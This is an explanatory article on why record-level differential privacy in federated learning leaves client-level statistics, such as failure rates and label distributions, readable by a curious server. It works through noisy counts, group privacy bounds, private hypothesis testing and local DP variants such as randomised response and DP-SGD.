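# Why record-level differential privacy does not protect population-level statistics in federated learning

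## What does record-level differential privacy promise a federated client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately. Each party, called a client, keeps its own dataset and sends a central server only an update, which is the gradient or the change in model weights that its data produce. Google introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes how Google has used it on Android phones for next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart replies. Researchers have also proposed it for hospitals, drug companies and reinsurers.

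Updates can leak information about the data behind them, so clients often add random noise before sending them. Differential privacy is the standard measure of what that noise hides. Its record-level form guarantees that changing one record in a client's dataset barely changes the probability of any output. But clients may have other secrets, many of them aggregates, such as how often a factory's machines fail or what share of a hospital's patients have a given disease.

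Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, consider a manufacturer that services heavy equipment at several customers' sites and wants a classifier that can tell one type of fault from another. The customers cannot readily pool their sensor data, so each site trains locally and the manufacturer runs the server. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the updates could still show that a site "exhibits unusually high failure rates", but their stated goal is to protect the individual records in each client's dataset. A failure rate is a property of the whole dataset, and a guarantee about one record at a time implies very little about it.

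Their test data, 1,600 simulated pump records divided equally among four clients, illustrate the mismatch. Each record belongs to one of four classes (healthy, leaking cylinder, locked inlet, bearing friction), and most of each client's records come from one class. A curious manufacturer would surely want to know which class dominates at each client. The main experiments measure accuracy, convergence and running time, but not whether the server could infer the dominant class from the noisy updates.

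### One round of training, and who sees it

Most federated systems train in rounds. In the version that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) takes as its template, the server picks a set of clients, and they download the current model weights together with a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The server aggregates the updates, applies the result to the shared model and begins again. The aggregation can be very simple. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, write it as a plain average. If K clients take part in round r and client i returns the weights θᵢ, the new model is

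$$\theta_r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

Other versions give clients with larger datasets more weight, in which case the server generally has to know how many records each client holds.

The server sees the most because, unless something prevents this, it receives each client's update separately in every round the client joins. The usual worry is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but learns what it can from the messages. Hernandez and colleagues also consider an eavesdropper on the connection, who would see the same updates. Fellow clients see less because the shared model they download each round mixes everyone's contributions. This mixing hides little in a small federation. With plain averaging and only two clients, for example, either client can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the result. Outsiders see the finished model, or perhaps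 only its predictions.

Some tools restrict who can see a client's update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing the individual ones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), by Google researchers, redefines federated learning around privacy principles instead of a fixed division of work between devices and server. The company's newer system relies on trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a processor that shield data from the machine's own operator. But *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that hiding updates from the coordinator does not by itself bound what the released model reveals. That requires limiting how much the model depends on the data, usually with differential privacy.

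### The definition, and the choice inside it

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. Here the output is a client's noisy update, or the whole series of updates that it sends during training. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta$$

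The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger privacy. Leaving aside δ, a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails, a budget of 0.1 ensures that switching from D to D′ can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. A budget of 1 allows a factor of 2.7. Budgets add up over a training run, though careful accounting makes the total grow more slowly than a plain sum. Hernandez and colleagues use a budget of 0.5 per round for 50 rounds on their benchmark datasets. Their total is about 3.7 instead of 25, which still allows an outcome to become about 40 times as likely.

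The guarantee depends on how "neighbouring" is defined. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, splits the definition into the privacy unit, meaning what counts as a single record, and the adjacency relation, meaning how two neighbours may differ. One neighbour may contain a record that the other lacks, or the two may have the same size and differ in one entry. Hernandez and colleagues use the second version, replacement. Replacing a record leaves the number of records unchanged, so their guarantee does not protect the size of a client's dataset.

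The unit matters far more. Under the same inequality, the guarantee covers patients if neighbouring datasets differ in everything one patient contributed, and hospitals if they differ in a whole hospital's participation. Naseri and colleagues use two such units. In their experiments, the noise that each client adds while training covers its records, and the noise that the server adds to the aggregate covers whole clients. The phrase "local differential privacy" can refer to more than one of these arrangements. A privacy budget quoted without its unit is therefore close to meaningless. Draft guidance from the US standards institute (NIST, 2023) likewise defines a guarantee by its privacy parameters and its unit together. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed that guidance as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

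Suppose a pump operator has 400 records, of which either 20 or 100 are faults. The inequality directly compares only neighbouring datasets, such as one with 20 faults and one with 19 or 21. The operator's two possible datasets differ in at least 80 records, so the inequality covers them only through group privacy, which links them by a chain of neighbours and loosens the bound at each step. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) warns that the resulting guarantee typically weakens as the number of records a client holds increases.

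The same choice of unit sets the amount of noise. Sensitivity is the most that one protected unit can change the quantity a client is about to release, and the noise has to be large enough to blur a change of that size. For the model update that client g sends, Hernandez and colleagues bound the sensitivity to a single record by

$$\Delta_g \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,L}{N_g\,(\rho+1/\eta_g)}$$

where L caps the length of a record's feature vector, N_g is the number of records at the client, and ρ and η_g are settings of the optimiser. The N_g is there because the training objective is an average, in which each record has a weight of one in N_g. Each client then adds Gaussian noise to every entry of its update, with standard deviation

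$$\sigma_g=\Delta_g\,\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε and δ are the part of the round's budget that goes to the model update. In the benchmark runs this works out at about eleven times the sensitivity bound. That sounds like a lot of noise, and for one record it is. But with the optimiser settings held fixed, a client with ten times the data needs only a tenth of the noise for the same budget.

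Very heavy noise would presumably hide a failure rate as well. At the smallest privacy budget Hernandez and colleagues tried on the pump data, 0.01 per round, there was so much noise that every private model performed poorly. The interesting cases are those where the model still learns something.

### Client statistics and federation-wide statistics

"Aggregate" can refer to either a client statistic or a federation-wide statistic. A client statistic describes one client's dataset. The most common example is the label distribution, the share of each class in the data. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), an honest-but-curious server tries to infer a chosen client's label distribution from the gradients that the client sends over successive rounds. A federation-wide statistic describes all clients' data combined, such as the share of bearing faults among all 1,600 pump records.

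Who can infer a statistic depends on whether it describes the pooled data or a single client's data. An outsider with the finished model may be able to learn about the pooled data, but would struggle to tell which client contributed what. The server receives each client's updates separately, so it can target a particular client. Fellow clients are in between, because they see only pooled results but know their own contribution to them. For example, if one of four equally sized sites learned the federation-wide fault rate, it could work out the average rate at the other three.

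Differential privacy is designed to allow the release of facts about a population. NIST gives the made-up example of a study finding that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Leaving one Joe out would hardly change the finding, so a differentially private analysis can reveal it, even though anyone can then make a fair guess about any Joe. Public surveys are meant to produce such findings. But for a federated client, the population is its own machines or patients, and the finding may be what it hoped to keep from the server.

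### Two guessing games

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) precisely defines attacks on aggregates as a game between a trainer and an attacker. Both know a base distribution D and two ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. For example, D could be a distribution of emails labeled as spam or not spam, where 80% of the emails have a negative tone under G₀ and 50% do under G₁. The game then runs as follows.

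1. The trainer secretly flips a fair coin, b, which comes up 0 or 1.
2. The trainer samples a dataset S from the altered distribution G_b(D).
3. The trainer trains a model on S.
4. The attacker receives the model.
5. The attacker guesses the coin.

The attacker's score, called the advantage, is how often the attacker answers "1" when the coin shows 1 minus how often the attacker answers "1" when it shows 0. Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero. An attacker who is right 80% of the time, whichever way the coin fell, has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the email example, a successful attack could reveal commercially sensitive information, since unusually negative emails near the end of a financial quarter may mean that the company is doing badly.

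The game gets harder as the two distributions get closer. Suri and Evans account for this by converting an attack's accuracy into the number of records an ideal attacker would need to draw directly from the training distribution to do as well. Distinguishing a 50% share from a 100% share with 95% accuracy corresponds to about three records, and distinguishing 50% from 52% with the same accuracy corresponds to about 42. The difference in shares that their own attacks needed varied a great deal with the data. On models trained on X-rays of hands, the best attacks averaged at least 75% accuracy once the shares of female patients differed by 20 percentage points. On models trained on census records, the shares of women had to differ by 50 points.

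Membership inference, the better-known attack, has its own game, which *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) presents alongside the others. The trainer draws a dataset from a known distribution, trains a model on it and flips a coin to choose between a record from the training set and a fresh record from the same distribution. The attacker receives the model and the chosen record and must guess whether the record came from the training set. The attacker is told the distribution at the start, whereas in Suri and Evans's game the distribution is the secret and no particular record matters.

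Differential privacy corresponds to a harsher version of the membership game. The attacker chooses the entire training set except for one place, and names two candidates for that place. The trainer flips a coin to choose between them, and the attacker has to tell from the model which one went in. Salem and colleagues quote the tightest known limit on the advantage:

$$\text{advantage}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

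With a negligible δ, this bound is about 0.05 for a privacy budget of 0.1 and 0.46 for a budget of 1. For the total budget of 3.7 in the benchmark runs, it is 0.95. That is a weak guarantee even for single records, although the bound assumes a worst-case attacker and real attackers usually do worse.

This opponent wrote all but one of the client's records, so before the game begins they already know the client's failure rate to within the contribution of one record. A guarantee built around such an opponent cannot have been meant to keep the failure rate secret.

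Salem and colleagues prove formally that a training procedure that resists the differential-privacy attacker also resists, sometimes under extra conditions, membership inference, attribute inference (guessing a missing field of a record) and the reconstruction of records. It need not resist property inference, their term for what Suri and Evans call distribution inference. They prove this by constructing a procedure that resists the differential-privacy attacker but is completely insecure against property inference. The proof establishes only that such procedures exist. Measuring how much a typical noisy update reveals takes experiments. Suri and Evans state more bluntly that differential privacy does not mitigate distribution inference, because it obscures the contributions of individual records while the attacker wants statistics about the records as a whole.

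Neither framework fits federated learning perfectly. Suri and Evans's attacker does not observe training, and Salem and colleagues concede that games, which run one step at a time, are awkward for describing many parties acting in parallel. The natural way to adapt the frameworks to a client statistic is to have the coin flip determine one client's data and to give the attacker that client's updates from every round. A server in that position also has the finished model, so it can do at least as well as an attacker who has only the model.

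### A few institutions or millions of phones

The gap between records and aggregates looks different in the two kinds of federation that Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) describe in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. "Cross-silo" federations are made up of companies or other organisations, usually fewer than a hundred, while "cross-device" federations are made up of up to millions of phones and similar devices. In a cross-silo federation, the server can identify each client, and the same clients can take part in round after round. The four pump operators each send 150 updates during training. A phone will probably join only once while a given model trains, as one of perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices in the round, and the server does not keep track of which phone is which. A server can therefore build up a picture of one client much more easily in a cross-silo federation.

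The unit of protection also means something different for a phone than for a hospital. A phone usually belongs to one person, so protecting the client is much the same as protecting the person, and a record-level guarantee would cover only one of that person's many messages. This is why *Differential Privacy as a Perk* favours the user as the unit wherever the natural owner of the data is a user. At a hospital, each person is a small part of the client. A guarantee for records, or for all the records of one patient, gives patients valuable protection but does almost nothing to protect the hospital's own secrets. Protecting the hospital means hiding its entire contribution, which in a federation of four equal clients is a quarter of all the data. This typically reduces accuracy more, which may be part of the reason why work on small federations so often protects only records, even when the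 secret at issue belongs to the site.

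## Why does noise that hides one record leave the totals readable?

Noise that protects a record only has to hide the difference one record can make. A total combines every record, so in a large dataset it is far larger than that noise. The simplest case is a client that releases a noisy count of a single label.

Take a hospital with 10,000 records that wants to release how many of them carry the label "pneumonia". If neighbouring datasets have the same size and differ in one record, their counts differ by at most one, so the sensitivity is 1. The hospital adds noise scaled to that sensitivity, a recipe that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) set out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper. The usual choice is the Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance z from zero is proportional to

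$$e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}$$

For the count, the scale b is 1/ε. Moving the true count by one then changes the density of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the ε-differential privacy guarantee.

At a privacy budget of 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale (Vadhan, 2017, *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*), so here it is just over 14 records. This noise gives each patient strong protection, but 14 records out of 10,000 is only 0.14 percentage points. If 30% of the hospital's records are pneumonia cases, the noisy share falls between 29.7% and 30.3% about 95% of the time.

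A clinic with 20 records would add the same amount of noise, because one record still changes its count by one. For the clinic, however, the noise has a standard deviation of about 71 percentage points. If 6 of its 20 records are pneumonia cases, the noisy count will be impossible, either below zero or above 20, about 40% of the time.

When a total is expressed as a share of the n records, one record moves it by 1/n, so the noise on the share has scale 1/(nε) and shrinks as the dataset grows. The difference between two shares that an attacker wants to tell apart, say 30% and 40%, stays the same as n grows.

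Releasing the whole label distribution adds only a little more error. Replacing a record lowers one label's count by one and raises another's by one, a total change of two. Laplace noise of scale 20 on every count is therefore enough for the entire list, whether it has two labels or a thousand. The standard deviation for each label rises to about 28 records, or 0.28 percentage points at the hospital.

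All this assumes that the number of records is public. Under the add-or-remove definition, which *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) uses, that number is also secret, and replacing a record counts as two steps instead of one. An attacker then has to estimate the size of the dataset as well as the count, but the size is itself a count and can be estimated the same way. Vadhan sees no big difference between the two definitions.

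*Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) calculates the error from dividing one noisy count by another. With a privacy budget of 0.1 for each count, the ratio is on average 1.02 times the true ratio if the larger count is 100, and 1.0002 times if it is 1,000. A single ratio is usually less accurate than these averages suggest. By the paper's variance formula, a ratio close to one would typically be off by about 20 percentage points at 100 records and about 2 at 1,000, so the method works well for a hospital but badly for a small ward.

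When a model update averages over records, its noise shrinks as the client's dataset grows, just as the noise on a count shrinks relative to the total. The effect of a label's share does not shrink. Suppose pneumonia records and healthy records push the model in different directions on average. Raising the share of pneumonia cases by 10 percentage points moves the average update by a tenth of the difference between those two pushes, however many records there are. A long update has noise in many entries, but a server that knows the direction of this shift can ignore the noise in all other directions. Whether a server can find that direction in practice has to be tested by experiment.

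### Group privacy and its limit on an attacker

The noisy count is one mechanism. To find out what the record-level guarantee implies for every mechanism that satisfies it, start with two datasets, D₀ and Dₖ, that differ in k records. Change the records one at a time, which gives a chain of neighbours D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ. With δ set to zero, each link costs a factor of e^ε:

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in A]\le\cdots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k)\in A]$$

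This is group privacy. It gives k records together a budget of kε.

Let an attacker know that the client holds either D₀ or Dₖ, and have to guess which from the output. Write p for the probability that the attacker answers "Dₖ" when that is correct, and q for the probability of the same answer when the client really holds D₀. The advantage is p − q, as in the guessing games. Group privacy applies to both possible answers and in both directions, so

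$$p\le e^{k\varepsilon}q \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-q\le e^{k\varepsilon}(1-p)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + (p − q) ≤ e^{kε}(1 − (p − q)), and rearranging that gives

$$p-q\;\le\;\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{k\varepsilon}+1}$$

With k = 1, this is the bound for a single record. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026) use the general form in *PrivCert*, a method for checking how well a private dataset supports the claims in a published report. They also show that if the shares in the two datasets differ by Δ, any estimator must have an average error of at least Δ/(2(e^{kε}+1)) on one of them.

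Suppose a label's share shifts by 10 points and the budget is again 0.1. At the clinic, the shift changes 2 of the 20 records, which limits the attacker's advantage to about 0.10. An attacker facing two equally likely datasets therefore guesses right no more than 55% of the time. At the hospital, the same shift changes 1,000 records, so kε is 100. The bound is then less than one part in 10⁴³ below 1, so it places no practical limit on the attacker.

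An empty bound does not prove that anything leaks. A client that ignores its data and sends pure noise satisfies the same guarantee and has the same empty bound, yet reveals nothing. Takahashi and Hiraoka also warn that their result is not evidence that differential privacy hides large differences. Proving leakage requires a mechanism that satisfies the guarantee but still reveals the secret, such as the noisy count. An attacker who sees the noisy count can pick whichever dataset has the closer true count. This guess fails only if the noise moves the count more than halfway towards the other dataset's true count, so the attacker's advantage is 1 − e^{−kε/2}.

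| Records at the client | Records changed by a 10-point shift | Standard deviation of the noisy share | Advantage from the noisy count | Upper bound on any advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2 | 71 points | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 points | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 40 | 3.5 points | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 points | 0.993 | 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.14 points | 1.000 | 1.000 |

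The last two columns are fairly close, so the noisy count reveals nearly as much as any release with this privacy budget could. The pump operator with 400 records, of which either 20 or 100 are faults, has less protection than the 400-record row shows because its two possible fault counts are 80 records apart. An attacker with the noisy count would tell them apart 99% of the time.

Federated clients often use Gaussian noise, which requires a small positive δ, and the guarantee for a group of records then fails at a smaller number of records. This is because δ, the allowance for failure, grows with each record added to the group. Vadhan shows that k records together get a budget of kε and an allowance of at most k·e^{kε}·δ, and that the guarantee becomes trivial once k exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, that happens at about 115 records. If two datasets differ by more records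 than this, group privacy no longer guarantees even that an attacker will sometimes be unsure which one was used.

### How many records a private test needs

Group privacy compares two fixed datasets, but in the distribution inference game the secret is the distribution the dataset was drawn from, so chance also affects how many pneumonia cases the dataset contains. This is a hypothesis testing problem, in which a test must decide whether n records were drawn independently from P or from Q. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) derives how many records a test needs to reach an advantage of at least 2/3 while satisfying record-level differential privacy.

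Their result uses two measures of how far apart P and Q are. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. For a single label it is just the difference between the two shares. The squared Hellinger distance is

$$H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

and without privacy the number of records needed is proportional to 1/H². If each record has only two possible values, such as pneumonia or not, the private version needs a number of records proportional to

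$$\frac{1}{H^2(P,Q)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}$$

Suppose the two possible shares are 45% and 55%. The first term is one over the square of the difference, or 100 records. The second term is 10 records for a privacy budget ε of 1, 100 for a budget of 0.1 and 1,000 for a budget of 0.01. These figures are orders of magnitude, since the theorem leaves the constants open. The second term is also the sample size at which a 10-point shift changes k = 1/ε records, so the group privacy budget kε equals 1.

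Whenever the first term dominates, privacy adds very little to the number of records the tester needs. For shares near one half, this happens once the privacy budget exceeds the difference in shares. Privacy can therefore add a smaller proportion of records when the difference is smaller. Telling 50% from 51% takes on the order of 10,000 records without privacy, and a budget of 0.1 adds only about 1,000.

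The best private test for telling P from Q is close to the best non-private one. Without privacy, the optimal test adds up the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over all the records, so a record counts for more when it is much likelier under one distribution than the other. Canonne and colleagues limit each record's contribution to a range that extends no more than ε on either side of zero, then add Laplace noise of a fixed size to the total. In the example of 45% and 55%, each record contributes 0.2 in one direction or the other. If ε is 0.2 or more, the limit would change nothing, and the total would keep growing with the number of records while the noise stayed the same.

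For records with more than two possible values the two-term formula can fail, and the general theorem has to separate very telling records from the rest. Define τ as the larger of

$$\sum_x\max\{P(x)-e^{\varepsilon}Q(x),0\}\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_x\max\{Q(x)-e^{\varepsilon}P(x),0\}$$

This is the part of one distribution that sticks out too far above the other for a private test to use at full strength. Let P′ and Q′ be the two distributions after trimming away an equal excess τ from each and rescaling. The required number of records is proportional to

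$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\tau+(1-\tau)H^2(P',Q')}$$

The trimmed excess contributes evidence only in proportion to the privacy budget, while the rest contributes as much as it would without privacy. If no record is informative enough to require trimming, τ is zero and the formula reduces to the non-private 1/H².

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) also conclude in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that, for privacy budgets of about 1 or more, privacy raises the number of records an optimal tester needs by at most a constant factor, whatever the two distributions are. For smaller budgets, the number grows at most in inverse proportion to the budget, up to a constant factor, so cutting the budget tenfold requires roughly ten times as much data at worst. Many practical budgets are well above 1, including the total of 3.7 in Hernandez and colleagues' benchmark runs.

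A client's whole label distribution is harder to test than one share, but not by much. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a private test for whether two samples come from the same distribution over K labels or from two distributions at least a distance t apart. Here t is the sum of the absolute differences between the labels' shares. The sample size it needs is proportional to

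$$\frac{\sqrt K}{t^2}+\frac{K^{2/3}}{t^{4/3}}+\frac{\sqrt K}{t\sqrt\varepsilon}+\frac{K^{1/3}}{t^{4/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}}+\frac{1}{t\varepsilon}$$

and for samples of equal size no private test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The first two terms do not involve the budget. Moving a tenth of the records from some labels to others gives t = 0.2. With 10 labels and a budget of 0.1, the sum is then about 300, against about 120 without the privacy terms. With 100 labels it is about 830, against 430. Ten times as many labels require less than three times as much data, and the relative cost of privacy actually falls.

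Statisticians proved these theorems to help honest analysts, but the theorems also apply to attackers. Anything computed from a private output satisfies the same privacy guarantee, a property Vadhan calls postprocessing. The client's release and the attacker's analysis of it therefore form a single private test. If the client has far fewer records than the best such test needs, no attacker who relies on the release can reliably tell P from Q, even with a method nobody has invented yet.

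When the client has many records, the theorems show only that some release with the same budget would let an attacker succeed. Like an empty bound, this does not demonstrate a leak from the update the client actually sends, which may reveal less because its purpose is to improve a model, not to distinguish P from Q.

Attackers often want to estimate the share rather than choose between two values. *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints* (Lalanne, Garivier and Gribonval, 2022) sets a limit on these estimates too, by applying group privacy to random datasets. Each record gets a random number between 0 and 1. In one imagined dataset, the record is a pneumonia case if its number is below p₁, and in the other, if its number is below p₂. Each dataset alone looks like an ordinary random sample, but the two differ only on records whose numbers fall between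 p₁ and p₂, which on average is n times the difference between the shares.

Applying group privacy to those records shows that, once n is at least 2/ε, any private estimate has a mean squared error of at least 1/(8(nε)²) for some value of the true share. With a budget of 0.1, the corresponding typical error is at least 18 percentage points for the clinic's 20 records, which gives the clinic real protection, and at least 0.035 points for the hospital's 10,000. The hospital's minimum is a quarter of the error that the noisy count already adds, so no private release could improve much on a simple count.

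A statistician, unlike an attacker, usually cares about the wider population, and random sampling limits how well any dataset represents it. If half the population has pneumonia, the number of cases in a random sample of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 50 records, and the privacy noise raises this only to about 52. *Instance-Optimal Differentially Private Estimation* (McMillan, Smith and Ullman, 2022) shows that, for a broad family of one-parameter problems, privacy noise starts to dominate the sampling error once the privacy budget falls below roughly 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 records and 0.22 for 20. For a server estimating the hospital's own share, there is no sampling error, so the privacy noise is the only obstacle.

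### When the totals are protected

Record-level privacy protects an aggregate when the answer depends on well under 1/ε records, which for a budget of 0.1 means well under ten. Takahashi and Hiraoka have an exact result of this kind. For example, a private system might be allowed to publish the claim "at least 30% of these records are pneumonia cases", provided it does so no more than 5% of the time when the claim is false. With a budget of 0.1, the system cannot have a 50% chance of publishing the claim until there are 24 more pneumonia records than the highest count for which the claim is false. At the hospital, 24 records is about a quarter of a percentage point, but the clinic has fewer than 24 records in total.

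So a small client gets some protection, but less than its size might suggest. The clinic can hide a 10-point shift, but it cannot really hide whether all of its patients have pneumonia or none do. Those two cases differ by 20 records, and someone who sees the noisy count can tell them apart about 82% of the time. Differences this large are plausible in federated learning, where clients often specialise, as the pump operators do. The clinic's protection also depends on an unusually strict budget. With a budget of 1, the standard deviation of its noisy count falls to 1.4 records, or about 7 percentage points.

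Repeated releases weaken the protection further. If the clinic released its count in each of 50 rounds, with a budget of 0.1 and fresh noise every time, a server could average the results and cut the standard deviation from 14 records to 2. The protection of both the aggregate and any single record depends on the total budget for everything the server receives, not on the noise in one round. A client that wants the protection of a 0.1 budget has to keep the total for all its rounds within 0.1.

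A large client can protect its totals only with a very small budget. Vallinayagam and colleagues calculate the smallest budget at which a private test can still succeed with n records. When records are plentiful, this budget is 1/(n·TV), up to constants. For the hospital and a 10-point difference, that gives 0.001, a hundredth of the budget in the example. A noisy count would then have a standard deviation of about 1,400 records, or 14 percentage points.

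But the model has to learn from the same noisy data. Vadhan considers differential privacy useless for budgets below 1/n, which is 0.0001 for the hospital. Below that point, replacing all its records would change the probability of any output by less than a factor of e, so the output hardly depends on the data. Between 0.0001 and 0.001, the hospital could contribute something, but only the coarsest facts about its patients, because the noise that hid the secret would also hide finer distinctions.

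Record-level noise can hide a property that only a few records have, however large the dataset is. Suppose a hospital wants to hide whether it has treated anyone with a certain rare disease, and it has treated three such patients. Replacing their three records would remove every trace of them, so with a budget of 0.1 an attacker's advantage is at most 0.15, even if the hospital has a million records. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes attempts to learn whether a property occurs at all as a special case of distribution inference, in which one of the two possible shares is zero.

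Canonne and colleagues show that privacy increases the number of records needed to tell a share of zero from a share of α. Without privacy constraints, a tester needs about 1/α records, since a single positive record settles the matter. A private tester needs about 1/(αε), enough to find roughly 1/ε positive records. For a disease with a 1% share and a privacy budget ε of 0.1, the requirement rises from about 100 records to about 1,000. The noise can therefore hide the presence of a disease when there are few cases, but not when there are many. If 1% of the hospital's 10,000 patients had the disease, the noisy count would reveal the presence of those 100 cases almost every time.

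Some aggregates depend on only a few records, even when every record has the property being measured. The longest stay at a hospital may depend on a single patient, while the average stay reflects them all. Lalanne and colleagues study a simple version of this problem, estimating the endpoints of an unknown interval from values spread evenly over it. Only the most extreme values provide much information about the endpoints, and privacy always worsens the best achievable estimate. For shares and averages, including failure rates and label distributions, the error added by privacy becomes small relative to the sampling error as the dataset grows.

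## What does "local differential privacy" protect when a client applies it?

Clients in federated learning usually send noisy updates rather than noisy counts, and researchers often describe the result as local differential privacy. "Local" means that the client adds the noise before sending anything to the server. The privacy unit, which is what the noise hides, is chosen separately. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) lists the deployment model (central or local) and the privacy unit as different decisions that both affect the guarantee. *FP-Fed* (2023), which describes a federated system for detecting browser fingerprinting, makes the same distinction for federated learning.

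The two choices coincide in a survey where each person holds one sensitive answer and randomises it before handing it over. The local guarantee then compares any two answers, x and x′, that the person might have, and any report y that might result:

$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

Neighbouring datasets are not needed here, because the person's only data is one answer. But a hospital is a single client with 10,000 records, so x could stand for one record or for everything the hospital sends. Researchers use "local differential privacy" for both cases, and for at least three procedures.

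| What the client does | What the noise hides | No need to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Randomises each record, then uses the noisy records | One record | The server, or even the client if people randomise their own records |
| Trains with DP-SGD, clipping each record's gradient | One record | The server |
| Clips its whole update and adds noise to it | The client's whole dataset | The server |

### Randomising each record

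The simplest way to randomise a record is randomised response, a technique that statisticians originally devised for surveys. Suppose each of the hospital's records has a yes-or-no label for pneumonia. The hospital flips each label with probability

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. With a privacy budget of 1, f is about 0.269. A pneumonia record is then 0.731/0.269, or about 2.7, times as likely as a healthy one to produce a noisy "yes", which is exactly the factor that a budget of 1 allows.

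The hospital can send the noisy labels to the server, or train on them and send an update. The update has the same guarantee as the noisy labels because of postprocessing. The guarantee covers only the labels, so anything else in the record, such as a scan, needs its own noise.

No single noisy label is reliable, but the server knows how often the hospital flips labels and can correct for it. If the true share of pneumonia cases is p, the share of noisy labels that read "yes" is on average

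$$r=(1-f)\,p+f\,(1-p)=f+(1-2f)\,p$$

and the server can solve this for p:

$$\hat p=\frac{r-f}{1-2f}$$

If 30% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, about 40.8% of the noisy labels will be "yes", and the formula converts 40.8% back to 30%.

If the records are a random sample from a wider population, this estimate of the population's share has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for the hospital's 10,000 records and 24 points for the small clinic's 20. Estimating only the client's own share involves no sampling error, so the standard errors are slightly smaller, at 0.96 and 21 points. In both cases, the server can estimate the share accurately for the hospital but not for the small clinic.

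Randomised response adds far more noise than a noisy count. With the same budget of 1, the noise on the hospital's count would have a standard deviation of 1.4 records, whereas the flipped labels leave an error of about 96 records, because the hospital randomises 10,000 labels instead of one count. The errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of records, and the error in the share still shrinks as the dataset grows.

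At strict budgets, the extra noise does protect aggregates. When ε is small, the standard error of the share is roughly 1/(ε√n). At ε = 0.1, the hospital's standard error is 10 percentage points, so a server could not easily distinguish a share of 30% from one of 40%. A noisy count with the same budget would reveal the share to within a fraction of a percentage point. But the hospital would be flipping 47.5% of its labels, and a model needs a great many records to learn anything from labels that are nearly random.

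The protection also depends on whether the hospital randomises its labels once or repeatedly. If it randomises them once and trains on the same noisy labels in every round, further rounds reveal nothing more about the true labels. If it instead randomised the true labels again in each of 50 rounds, with a budget of 1 each time, and sent the results, a server that could match up the reports on each record could take the majority of the 50. It would then get only about three of the 10,000 labels wrong.

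### Running DP-SGD on the client

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, adds the noise during training instead of to the data. The client repeats the following steps.

1. It draws a random batch of B records.
2. It computes the gradient for each record separately.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a chosen clipping length C to exactly C.
4. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divides by B.
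5. It uses the result to adjust its copy of the model.

In symbols, the noisy average for one batch is

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i and σ, the noise multiplier, sets the strength of the privacy. After some number of steps the client sends its new weights to the server.

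Patients have to trust the hospital, which works with their raw records, but not the server, because the hospital adds the noise before sending its update. Naseri and colleagues use this procedure as their version of local differential privacy. Their formal definition, like the survey definition, compares any two inputs, but they acknowledge that the noise protects only records.

Clipping limits the protection to records. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 2C, since the old and new gradients each have length at most C. The sensitivity therefore does not depend on how many other records are in the batch.

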